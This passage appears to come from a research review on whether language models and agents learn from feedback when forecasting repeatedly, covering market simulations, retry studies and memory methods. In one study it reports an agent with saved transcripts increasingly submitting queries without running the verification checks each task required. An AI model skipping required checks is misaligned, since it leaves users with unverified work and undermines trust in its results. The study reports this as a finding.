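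Trivial questions have the same effect. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another needed no real forecasting, because the resolution date gave away the answer, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth. A few such questions only weaken the test, but if every question in a sequence is trivial, a model could pass without using any feedback.

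Random guessing passes for the opposite reason, because its errors are so large and erratic that they bury any pattern. Suppose a model in the warehouse test ignores the manager's report and names a random number between 440 and 840. Its errors average zero across the warehouses, and successive errors have a correlation of 0.004, far too small to detect with 1,000 forecasts. But its mean squared error is about 26,900, compared with 104 for the ideal learner at the last forecast. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which Patton and Timmermann describe as a standard test, also detects guessing:

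outcome = a + b × forecast + remainder.

In this regression, a good forecaster should have a = 0 and b = 1, whereas random guesses give a b of about zero. Memorized and trivial answers also pass, so the tester still has to compare the model's performance with and without feedback on the answers. If the model does equally well without that feedback, its uncorrelated errors are not evidence of learning.

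| Cause | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One event decides many questions | Errors in the same direction on related questions | Group questions by event; ask for conditional forecasts |
| The world changes after feedback | Errors jump at a certain date, then shrink if the model learns | Date the change from outside evidence; compare with a learner that knows about it |
| One kind of error costs more | A steady lean toward the cheaper error, larger when uncertainty is greater | Ask for the probability before the decision; test the change in cost instead of the error |
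| Ambiguous answers | Errors concentrated on disputed questions | Have two people resolve them; repeat the analysis without disputed questions |
| Late or revised answers | Early answers nearly all yes; scored answers differ from those the agent heard | Wait for all deadlines; save answers as delivered |
| Blocks of hard questions | Runs of misses and high Brier scores, but no lean in the signed errors | Test signed errors with a statistic that allows for changing variance |
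| Random noise in the answers | Weak correlation; different answers to the same prompt | Average repeated answers, or use one as an instrument for another |
| Noise in stated beliefs | High beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise | Use an earlier belief as an instrument |
| Memorized answers | Almost no error from the first question on | Ask what the model remembers; hide names; use newer events |
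| Trivial questions | Almost no error, even without feedback | Remove questions whose wording or resolution date reveals the answer |
| Random guessing | Uncorrelated but very large errors | Regress outcomes on forecasts; compare with the ideal learner |

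## Results from language models that forecast numbers repeatedly

Henning and colleagues ran the study closest to the test described so far. For each of six language models, they ran three simulated markets in which 20 copies of the model traded a stock for 30 periods. The stock paid 0.4 or 1 unit of cash per period and converted to 14 units at the end. Cash earned 5% interest per period, so the stock was worth 14 units throughout. Each copy forecast the market price every period. Before its next forecast, it saw the actual price, its past forecasts and any notes it had kept, so feedback could reach it through both its context and its saved notes.

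GPT-3.5, as noted earlier, did worst on the mean-error test but best on the autocorrelation test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a mean error of only 0.09, yet it and Grok-2 had the smallest share of traders with no significant autocorrelation. (Henning and colleagues give GPT-3.5's mean error as −2.41 in their text and −1.54 in their summary statistics. The smaller figure fits better with the average price of 16.48 and the average forecast of 17.98.)

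Both results can be true because the autocorrelation test leaves out the mean error. Two invented forecasters illustrate the difference.

| Forecaster | Eight errors in order | Mean error | Autocorrelation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered, with runs | +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Biased, without runs | −2, −1, −1, −2, −2, −1, −1, −2 | −1.5 | −0.13 | 2.5 |

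The second forecaster's autocorrelation is exactly what one would expect from eight errors in random order, but its forecasts are always too high.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors were also tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.49. At least half were exactly zero, so the correlation must come from the minority of periods in which it missed. Even if its successive errors had a correlation of 0.5, correcting for this would reduce its mean squared error by only about 0.06. Removing GPT-3.5's constant bias, which the autocorrelation test did not detect, would reduce that model's mean squared error by about 2.4, or 39%, using the smaller figure for the bias.

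A trader that passed may still have had correlated errors. With 29 pairs of errors, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. GPT-3.5's errors were also erratic, with one forecast 16 too high, which can hide a pattern. All 20 copies in a market were forecasting the same price, so the 60 traders for each model did not give 60 independent results.

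The payment rule gave traders little reason to correct small errors. A forecast earned the full reward if it was within 2.5 of the price, and at least three-quarters of GPT-3.5's forecasts for the current period met that standard. The rule doesn't explain the errors in its longer-range forecasts, which were too high by an average of 6.1 five periods ahead and 8.6 ten periods ahead. These errors grew as the market went on. GPT-4o's forecasts also started too high, but its errors moved toward zero in later periods, as expected if it was learning. Without a comparison group that received no feedback, however, it's impossible to tell whether GPT-4o learned or the price became easier to forecast.

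All six models date from November 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the models of December 2026. Henning and colleagues also ran 19 markets with human participants, 342 in total. Prices in those markets averaged 31, more than twice the stock's value, and people underestimated the current price by an average of about 1.6.

### When forecasts determine the price

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants repeatedly predict a price, see the result and predict again, without trading. A formula turns their average forecast into the price. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated an experiment of this kind from 2009, replacing the people with copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Six copies forecast the price for 50 periods in one of two markets:

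- Self-reinforcing: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise
- Self-correcting: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

The self-reinforcing market resembles a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. The self-correcting market resembles a market for crops, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest pushes the price down. Both have an equilibrium of 60, so if everyone forecasts 60, the price will be 60 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

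Suppose everyone forecasts 81. Without noise, the price is (20/21) × 84 = 80 in the self-reinforcing market and (20/21) × 42 = 40 in the self-correcting one. The errors are −1 and −41, although the forecasts are equally far from equilibrium. If everyone then adjusts their forecast by half of the error, the next forecast is 60.5 in the self-correcting market, which is close to equilibrium, but 80.5 in the self-reinforcing one, which is almost as far from equilibrium as before.

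Participants can learn little from feedback in the self-reinforcing market because the price follows their forecasts. Their earnings fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7. If everyone forecast 81, each participant would still earn 98% of the maximum in the self-reinforcing market, but nothing in the self-correcting one. If a group settled on a forecast of 63, its average error in the self-reinforcing market would be −0.14. Detecting that error against the noise with 80% probability would take about 96 periods, almost twice the length of the experiment.

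The market also affects the correlation of the errors. The table shows what happens if all six participants always repeat the latest price.

| | Self-reinforcing | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|
| First three errors after everyone forecasts 81, without noise | −1, −0.95, −0.91 | −41, +39.0, −37.2 |
| Long-run correlation of successive errors, with noise | −0.02 | −0.98 |
| Long-run mean squared error, compared with forecasting 60 | 2% higher | 42 times as high |

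These participants would almost certainly pass an autocorrelation test in the self-reinforcing market once the initial deviation had faded, even though they never work out how the market behaves. They would fail badly in the self-correcting market, where their errors would alternate in sign. The self-correcting market is therefore a better test of whether an agent learns from its errors, and a series that the agent can't influence is better still.

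The models' results fit this analysis. In the self-correcting market, people usually reached equilibrium within 10 periods, GPT-4 in 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 in about 25. GPT-3.5's swings sometimes grew before they shrank. In the self-reinforcing market, some groups of people were still fluctuating at the end, and GPT-3.5 made large, slow swings. GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, where there was little in the price to show that anything was wrong.

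These results come from runs in which each agent could see its last three replies, including the reasoning behind its forecasts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues varied this number, which they called memory, but always gave each agent the full list of past prices and its own past forecasts. GPT-4 did not converge in either market with a memory of one reply, but it did with three or five. Apparently GPT-4 could not learn from the numbers alone and also needed some record of how it had interpreted them. They queried the models in March and April 2024, and newer models that reason at length before answering may not need this record.

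The study also estimated how strongly the agents extrapolated recent price changes. In the self-reinforcing market, people added an average of 67% of the latest change to their forecasts. GPT-4 did about the same, and GPT-3.5 extrapolated more. In the self-correcting market, the average for people was zero, and the models' values were close to zero. The models adapted their forecasting to the kind of market, but the instructions specified which kind it was, so they didn't have to learn this from their errors.

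One of GPT-3.5's bubbles burst partly because of random variation in a single answer. An agent forecast 2.5 less than it had in the previous period, even though it wrote that it expected a further increase. This changed the direction of the price, and the other agents gradually followed.

### Bubbles and adaptation in newer models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different self-reinforcing market, where the current price depends on forecasts of the next one:

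price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

In the price formula, 3 is the stock's average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so the stock is worth 3/0.05 = 60. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods, with forecasts capped at 1,000. They knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and they saw past prices, their own forecasts and their earnings. They forecast the next price before they knew the current one, so a tester would have to pair each error with the one two periods earlier.

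Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They did not test for serial correlation, but ran the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on each agent's forecasts and called an agent biased if its forecasts failed the test. The table shows the five models that formed bubbles, four of the ten that did not, and people in the original 2008 experiment.

| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Biased agents |
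|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 100% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 75% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 22% |
| People | 6 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Bubbles can occur without a failure to learn from forecast errors, and vice versa. OpenAI's o3 formed a bubble every time, but few of its agents were measurably biased, whereas GPT-4o Mini never formed one and all of its agents were biased. In this market, forecasts can be perfect while the price moves ever farther from the stock's value. If everyone expects the next price to be 165, the current price is 168/1.05 = 160. If everyone then expects 170.25, the price is 165, exactly as forecast. The gap between price and value can keep growing this way, by 5% per period, until the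 forecasts reach the limit of 1,000. In most of o3's bubbles, the gap did not grow significantly faster than this. That doesn't prove o3's forecasts were accurate, since a bubble that lasts only a few periods provides little data for either test.

Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on, so more reasoning did not always reduce them. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to extrapolate in sophisticated ways but not capable enough to settle on the stock's true value.

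When six different models shared a market, the outcome became unpredictable. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced them without other models in the market. Some bubbles came after 25 fairly calm periods, so an agent that had learned from the early prices could still mispredict the later ones.

The best evidence of learning comes from markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one copy of another model. In markets with only copies of itself, Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 in every period and was always right. With five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started at 60 but switched to following the trend once the announced prices differed from 60. GPT-5 Mini did the same, though more gradually. The models' instructions were the same in both kinds of market, so the change must have come from the prices and earnings they saw.

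The adaptation was far from complete. Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 535.5 per period and GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1, while perfect forecasts would have earned 1,300. Gemini 3 Flash did better because it tried to predict the other agents' forecasts instead of just extrapolating the price. This strategy also made the market less stable. Bubbles formed and burst faster with Gemini 3 Flash in the market than with six copies of Qwen3-14B, while GPT-5 Mini slowed their formation.

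Prior knowledge may have helped some of the models. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions and asked them to identify the experiment, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 recognized it. None of them knew how high the original bubbles had gone, and Saxena and colleagues concluded that prior knowledge did not drive their main results. Still, a model that forecasts 60 from the start has not learned that value from feedback, whether it remembers the experiment or calculates the value by dividing 3 by 0.05.

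### Series that forecasts cannot influence

Other studies use a computer-generated series, so the agent's forecasts don't affect the outcomes. They follow an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), in which people saw 40 past values of a series and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing each new value before the next round. Each value equals the previous one multiplied by a persistence between 0 and 1, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. At a persistence of 0, past values contain no information about the next one, and the best forecast is always zero. At 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value. People forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, especially when the true persistence was low.

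Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, kept the feedback but shortened the game to five rounds. In each round, the models received a chart of the series and the whole conversation so far, including their own forecasts. The researchers generated 100 series for each level of persistence. They estimated the persistence implied by a model's forecasts by measuring how closely the forecasts followed the latest value.

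When forecasting the next value, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated it, as people do. The larger models also overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling them the general form of the equation made their next-value forecasts worse, whereas it had made no difference to people.

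The study can't show much about learning during the game. By the fifth round, a model has seen 44 values, up from 40 at the start, so even an ideal learner would hardly change its estimate of the persistence. Bini and colleagues also combined the five rounds in their estimates, so the results don't show whether errors shrank from one round to the next. A longer game that started with only a few past values would be a better test.

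### Forecasts from a supplied history

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, the latest 40 values of the same kind of series in each round and asked it to forecast the next two changes. These values included the outcomes of earlier rounds, but the prompt they describe did not include the model's earlier forecasts. The model could learn how the series behaved but could not see its own mistakes, so persistent bias in such a study shows that a model misreads evidence but cannot show that it ignores corrections.

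The model forecast each value after the first at two points, two steps ahead and then one step ahead. Gao and colleagues regressed the error of the later forecast on the revision from the earlier one. A negative coefficient means the model tends to revise too far.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Coefficient at persistence 0 | Coefficient at persistence 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| Told to be a sophisticated, rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
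| Warned against extrapolating recent trends | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned on ideal forecasts | −0.073 | −0.027 |

At a persistence of 0, the original model's error was about 4.6 lower when it revised its forecast up by 10 than when it made no revision. Part of this could be due to noise in the forecasts, which can look like overreaction. Either way, the forecasts were much too variable. Their standard deviation was 18.9, almost as large as that of the series, when the best forecast was a constant zero. Because the next value is independent of the past, this implies a mean squared error about 89% above the minimum.

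Slow learning can't explain such a large excess variation in the forecasts. A forecaster estimating both the average and the persistence from 40 values would make forecasts with a standard deviation of only about 4.5. The original model's forecasts varied about as much as if it had repeated the latest value each time. A forecaster that does this has a learning rate of 1. When the persistence is 0, its successive errors have a correlation of −0.5, so a test for only positive correlation would miss the problem.

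*Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in language models that forecast stock returns from past returns. The models expected trends to continue, although individual stocks' short-term returns tend to reverse. In simulations, the models extrapolated more when the series was less persistent, and changing the prompt did little to correct the bias.

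Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Gao and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a history with the ideal forecast. On new series, none of the six coefficients (one for each persistence level tested) differed significantly from zero, and at a persistence of 0 the standard deviation of the forecasts fell to 4.0. Training can therefore correct the bias, but the model learned from answers calculated by someone who knew how the series worked, not from its own errors.

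In a second experiment, which came closer to learning from outcomes, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the actual monthly returns of large US companies from 2001 to 2011, then tested it on 2016 to 2024. Before fine-tuning, a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 3.9 points. After fine-tuning, it lowered the forecast by 1.2 points. The reversal in actual returns was about 0.5 points, so the fine-tuned model somewhat overestimated it.

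Fine-tuning reduced the model's extrapolation bias but made its average forecast worse. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as the actual returns, while the fine-tuned model's averaged 2.9%, an average error (actual minus forecast) of −1.8 percentage points a month. The regressions that Gao and colleagues used to measure extrapolation could not detect this error because they subtract the average for each company and each month.

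## Results from feedback given in context or kept as notes

Feedback can change a model's answers without correcting the cause of its errors. In the warehouse test, suppose a manager reports 640 crates, the model forecasts 580 and the auditor finds 566. If the model is asked about that shipment again, either immediately or a month later, it may just repeat the auditor's count. It has learned how much the manager exaggerates only if it also subtracts more from the manager's report on a different shipment. Errors on new questions stop persisting only when a model corrects a general bias like this one. Most studies of feedback to language models measure whether a model improves when it retries the same item or avoids a mistake when the same task comes up again, both of which are easier.

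### Good and bad surprises

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines. Each of four imaginary casinos had two machines, which paid out either 25% or 75% of the time. The model made 96 choices, and before each one its prompt listed all the earlier choices and payouts. The learning rates that best explained its choices were 0.87 after better-than-expected results and 0.10 after worse-than-expected ones. People in an earlier experiment also learned more from better-than-expected results, but the difference was smaller.

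A forecaster with these two rates would stay too optimistic no matter how long it played. If a machine pays out with probability p, the forecaster's estimate stops drifting when its upward and downward adjustments balance on average, which happens at

0.87p / (0.87p + 0.10(1 − p)).

The estimate would average 74% for a machine that pays out 25% of the time and 96% for one that pays out 75% of the time, giving average errors of −0.49 and −0.21. The better machine would still get the higher estimate, so the forecaster could choose well despite its bias. Claude v1.3's choices did improve. The amount it lost by not picking the better machine fell from about 9 cents per visit to 5.

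This experiment tests for a general bias only indirectly, because the model never stated a forecast. A model that tends to repeat earlier choices regardless of the results could also appear to learn little from losses.

In another version, the prompt also revealed what the machine the model had not chosen would have paid. The model learned more from bad surprises about that machine than from good ones, so for both machines it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt described someone else's choices. A forecasting test could check for the same effect by attributing the model's old forecasts to another forecaster in half of the sequences.

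Schubert and colleagues also trained small agents to earn as much as possible in such games, and these agents developed the same pattern. Unequal learning may therefore be a sensible way to choose between machines, though it would be a poor way to forecast their payouts.

### Is updating in context Bayesian?

If a model answers the same question repeatedly, its earlier answers give it no new information about the question. A Bayesian learner's probabilities should therefore stay the same on average, as the martingale property requires. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. The average probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers put five separately generated answers into the prompt beforehand. Falck and colleagues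 (2024) had found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

As Kim and colleagues point out, stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove that it holds. The experiment gave the model no feedback on how questions resolved, so it measured whether the model was self-consistent, not whether it corrected errors.

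In the biochemical study by Akke and colleagues, the models did receive new data. Each model had ten rounds to find the best candidate in a large set, such as the combination of ingredients and temperature that gives the highest yield. In each round it proposed three to ten experiments and then saw the results. Another model read its reasoning and estimated its beliefs, such as how likely it thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination. As a check, the researchers also inferred beliefs from the proposed experiments, and the two measures correlated at 0.76.

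Besides the regression slope described earlier, the researchers measured excess movement. If a belief is p, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian learner, the squared changes in belief add up, on average, to the reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a belief goes from 50% to 90% and then back to 60%. The squared changes are 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.25, but the uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. A Bayesian learner could follow this path occasionally, but a learner that does so regularly is reacting too strongly to each result.

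All five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed their beliefs too much, whether the prompt named the chemicals, hid their names or left out the chemistry. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones. *Martingale Score* had found the opposite when models reasoned without receiving new data: they tended to entrench their existing beliefs.

The models also kept proposing experiments close to those already in the prompt, which Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. They mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92% of the time, but for models without a statistical tool, stating a stronger intention to explore did not lead to more novel choices. Telling them to explore made no difference. In a further test, the researchers removed the list of past results but let the models consult a statistical tool trained on those results. The models then explored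 more, although their scores didn't clearly improve.

Context-stickiness makes the shuffled-feedback arm of a forecasting test harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that models did no worse in such experiments when the results in the prompt were shuffled, and concluded that the models were insensitive to feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest another explanation. Shuffling the results leaves the list of past experiments unchanged, and that list may determine which experiment the model chooses next. A model that reacts strongly to its history could therefore do equally well with true and shuffled results if it relies on the list of experiments instead of their results.

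Each run in this study was a single search, so the study measured updating within one task. If a model overreacted in the same way to answers about a stable bias, its forecast errors would tend to alternate in sign instead of keeping the same sign.

### Another try at the same task

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten tries at each question in nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing it. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four tries. Accuracy then leveled off below what the researchers estimated a model could reach by following all the feedback. On problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15% to 25% below that level.

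The shortfall is more informative than the improvement, because the researchers kept every correct answer and retried only the wrong ones. Accuracy therefore could not fall, and some of the gain may have come from having more tries. A model that crossed off each wrong answer would need at most four tries on a question with four options, but models often went back to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Better explanations did help. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

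Newer models also fail to use feedback fully when they retry a task. For *Seq@K*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 842 revised answers and found that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. In one task, GPT-5.2 had instructions to give advice about side jobs and decline other questions, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that it should have declined, but every revision kept the answer and changed only the recommended side job.

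On coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Even revisions that addressed every comment often failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

*Seq@K* also included a comparison with no feedback. The next table covers five models on a set of tasks that require specialist knowledge.

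| What the model received after a failed attempt | Failed requirements fixed in a later attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent new attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only the fact that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that didn't know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that knew the grading criteria | 73.8% |

About half of the repairs that followed a well-informed critique might have happened without any feedback. Being told only that an attempt had failed was more useful for coding, where a model can find the error itself. This feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of success within five attempts by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts.

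Like *Feedback Friction*, *Seq@K* measures only retries of the same item.

### Copying a failed answer

A model may repeat a failed action partly because the action appears in its prompt. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) as they called software tools, for example to look up a contact. When a call fails, most agent software adds both the call and the error message to the model's prompt. In this experiment, this made the models more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward.

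The error message might have confused the models, or they might have copied text from the prompt. To separate these explanations, Gumaan kept the failed call in the prompt and changed only the reply that followed it. The table shows how much the log-probability of writing the failed call rose compared with a prompt that had no record of the attempt. Each increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

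| Record of the attempt in the prompt | Average increase in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The call and a neutral acknowledgment | 14.5 |
| The call and a false report of success | 16.6 |
| The call and the true error message | 17.4 |
| A description of the failure, without the call itself | 4.1 |

The neutral acknowledgment contains no information about whether the call worked, so its effect of 14.5, which is 83% of the total effect of 17.4, must come from the presence of the call. The remaining 2.9 is the effect of the error message. This effect would have been strongly negative if the models had used the message properly, but it was slightly positive, perhaps because the message named the tool and the faulty argument again. The models reacted almost the same way to a report of success as to a report of failure.

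In a second experiment, three of the models repaired Python programs. Here the error message did make the failed program slightly less likely, so the models could make some use of such messages, but the effect of copying was typically about 61 times as large.

These results explain why some remedies worked better than others. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model was then working from the same text that had led to the failed call.

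The experiment measures only retries of the same step in very small models. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the two smallest repeated the failed call word for word in more than 40% of cases, while two others never did. Copying was weaker in larger models from the same family. Qwen3 Coder Flash is larger than any of these models and also often repeated itself, but *Seq@K* did not test whether copying was the cause.

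Running the same questions with and without the model's old forecasts in the prompt can distinguish copying those forecasts from failing to use feedback. A version with the old forecasts but no answers would also show how much the model shifts its new forecasts toward the old ones without feedback.

### Lessons for later tasks

A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a good solution by luck, so its best score can rise even if it learns nothing. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tested for this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 difficult tasks. In one condition the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 out of 100 and the restarts 36.1.

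The 6.9-point difference shows that keeping earlier work helps, but the agent kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons. A programmer who spends twelve hours on one project will usually get further than the best of six programmers who spend two hours each, even without becoming a better programmer. The comparison therefore measures improvement within one task. To isolate the effect of the lessons, a tester could give each new two-hour attempt the feedback from the previous ones but not the files.

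*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn general rules by playing 20 invented text-based games, whose rules were hidden and often odd. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times. Ten of the games stayed the same between plays, so they tested whether an agent avoided repeating a mistake. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout changed while the rules did not. These games come closer to testing whether an agent corrects a general bias, although the researchers recorded scores, not signed errors.

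The game logs contain clear examples of ignored feedback. In the game POISONER, the player serves dishes to a king and must infer his tastes from which ones he accepts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu and ignored the king's earlier reactions. Kimi K3 used them to decide which property of the food to test next.

Other agents drew too broad a lesson from a single result. One used Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each game. In GEMFORGE, where players combine ingredients to make gems, this agent saw one combination fail and added a rule against trying many others, including one that would have worked. The rule also kept the agent from discovering its mistake, since it never tried those combinations. In a forecasting test, the agent sees the outcome whatever it predicts, so it could still correct a false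 lesson of this kind.

Li and colleagues measured how much scores rose per game when everything stayed the same and when the details changed.

| Model | Points gained per game, same details | Points gained per game, changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game repeated exactly, but lost more than half of that advantage when the details changed. In a game about office bosses, it tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning, while Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. A test that only repeats the same questions would rank Sonnet 5 above Opus 5, although Opus 5 applied more of what it learned to new situations.

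Knowing a rule did not always prevent the error either. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, then filled the safe rooms too early and had none left for a later guest. In forecasting, this would resemble a model that writes "the manager overstates by about 75" in its notes but subtracts only 60.

### Repairs that last

An agent that fails a task and then succeeds on a second try may have been lucky. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tested how long such corrections lasted. In their method, Self-Direction, an agent studies its failed attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The method then trains a small set of added weights on these examples and stores the added weights for later use, leaving the original weights unchanged.

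The researchers gave the agent, based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, three more encounters with 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing up to two tries each time. For comparison, the unmodified model had the same number of tries but kept no lessons.

| | Solved at the first encounter | Solved at the first two | Solved at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42 | 22 | 18 |
| With stored lessons | 52 | 40 | 35 |

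Of the repairs made with stored lessons, 76.9% lasted to the second encounter and 67.3% to the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for the unmodified model. Because the unmodified model retained nothing, its figures measure how often a success recurs by chance on tasks it can sometimes solve. The lessons made repairs last longer, but 133 of the 185 mistakes remained uncorrected at the first encounter.

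This part of the study measures whether an agent avoids repeating a mistake on the same task. Kansal and colleagues also tested whether lessons carried over to new tasks. They stored lessons from 28 failures on the easiest questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and made them available for 86 harder questions. The number answered correctly rose from 35 (40.7%) to 44 (51.2%). A second try without the lessons would have raised the number to only 37, so the lessons accounted for about seven of the nine additional successes.

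In normal use, Self-Direction starts with the unmodified model and loads a stored lesson only after an attempt fails. This protects the model's existing abilities and suits tasks that allow a second try. A forecaster, however, has to commit to an answer before the outcome is known. If it used its lessons only after a forecast had proved wrong, its first answers would keep the same bias, and a test of serial correlation would detect that bias. The system would have to load the lessons before forecasting to benefit from them.

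### Transcripts, notes and weights

The studies disagree about where an agent should store what it learns. On GAIA, Kansal and colleagues found that training an agent's reflections into added weights gave a success rate 10.3 percentage points higher than putting them in its prompt. Collecting the reflections in a shared text file also did worse than training. The full method raised the success rate by 17.0 points over a single attempt, but giving the unmodified model three attempts raised it by 10.9 points without any lessons.

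In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from context. They gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences of related tasks, such as different bug fixes in the same code library or different queries to the same database. Some versions of the agent kept transcripts of earlier attempts in the prompt. Others used reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make successful behavior more likely. The table shows the best version of each kind, averaged over four groups of tasks.

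| What changed between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, through reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context, through saved transcripts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Kansal and colleagues mostly trained the model on a lesson for one failed task and then retried that task, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so the latter's results measure transfer to new tasks, as a forecasting test would. The method of changing the weights also mattered. A second method, which trained the model to imitate its own answers when it had extra information, scored 27.1%, slightly less than no adaptation.

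This study's design is the easiest in this section to turn into a test of serial correlation. A pass or fail alone has no direction, but if the tester asked the agent before each task how likely it was to succeed, each result would give a signed forecast error. The agent could then use earlier results to correct overconfidence on later tasks.

Saved transcripts helped the agent learn how the database worked, which was useful for later tasks, but they also led it to skip checks that each new task still required. As it became familiar with the database, it increasingly submitted corrected queries without first running any queries to check them. In the last task of one sequence, all 16 attempts with transcripts skipped this check, while the unadapted model always ran a query first. Adding reinforcement learning restored most of the checking over time.

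A short note saves space but can lose the evidence behind a conclusion. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in their games, using three models. The next table shows how much two of those models' average scores rose between the first and last games of a series.

| What the agent kept from earlier games | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete transcripts | +16.9 | +11.4 |
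| Lessons written after each game (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| A collection of reusable lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful games only (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 |

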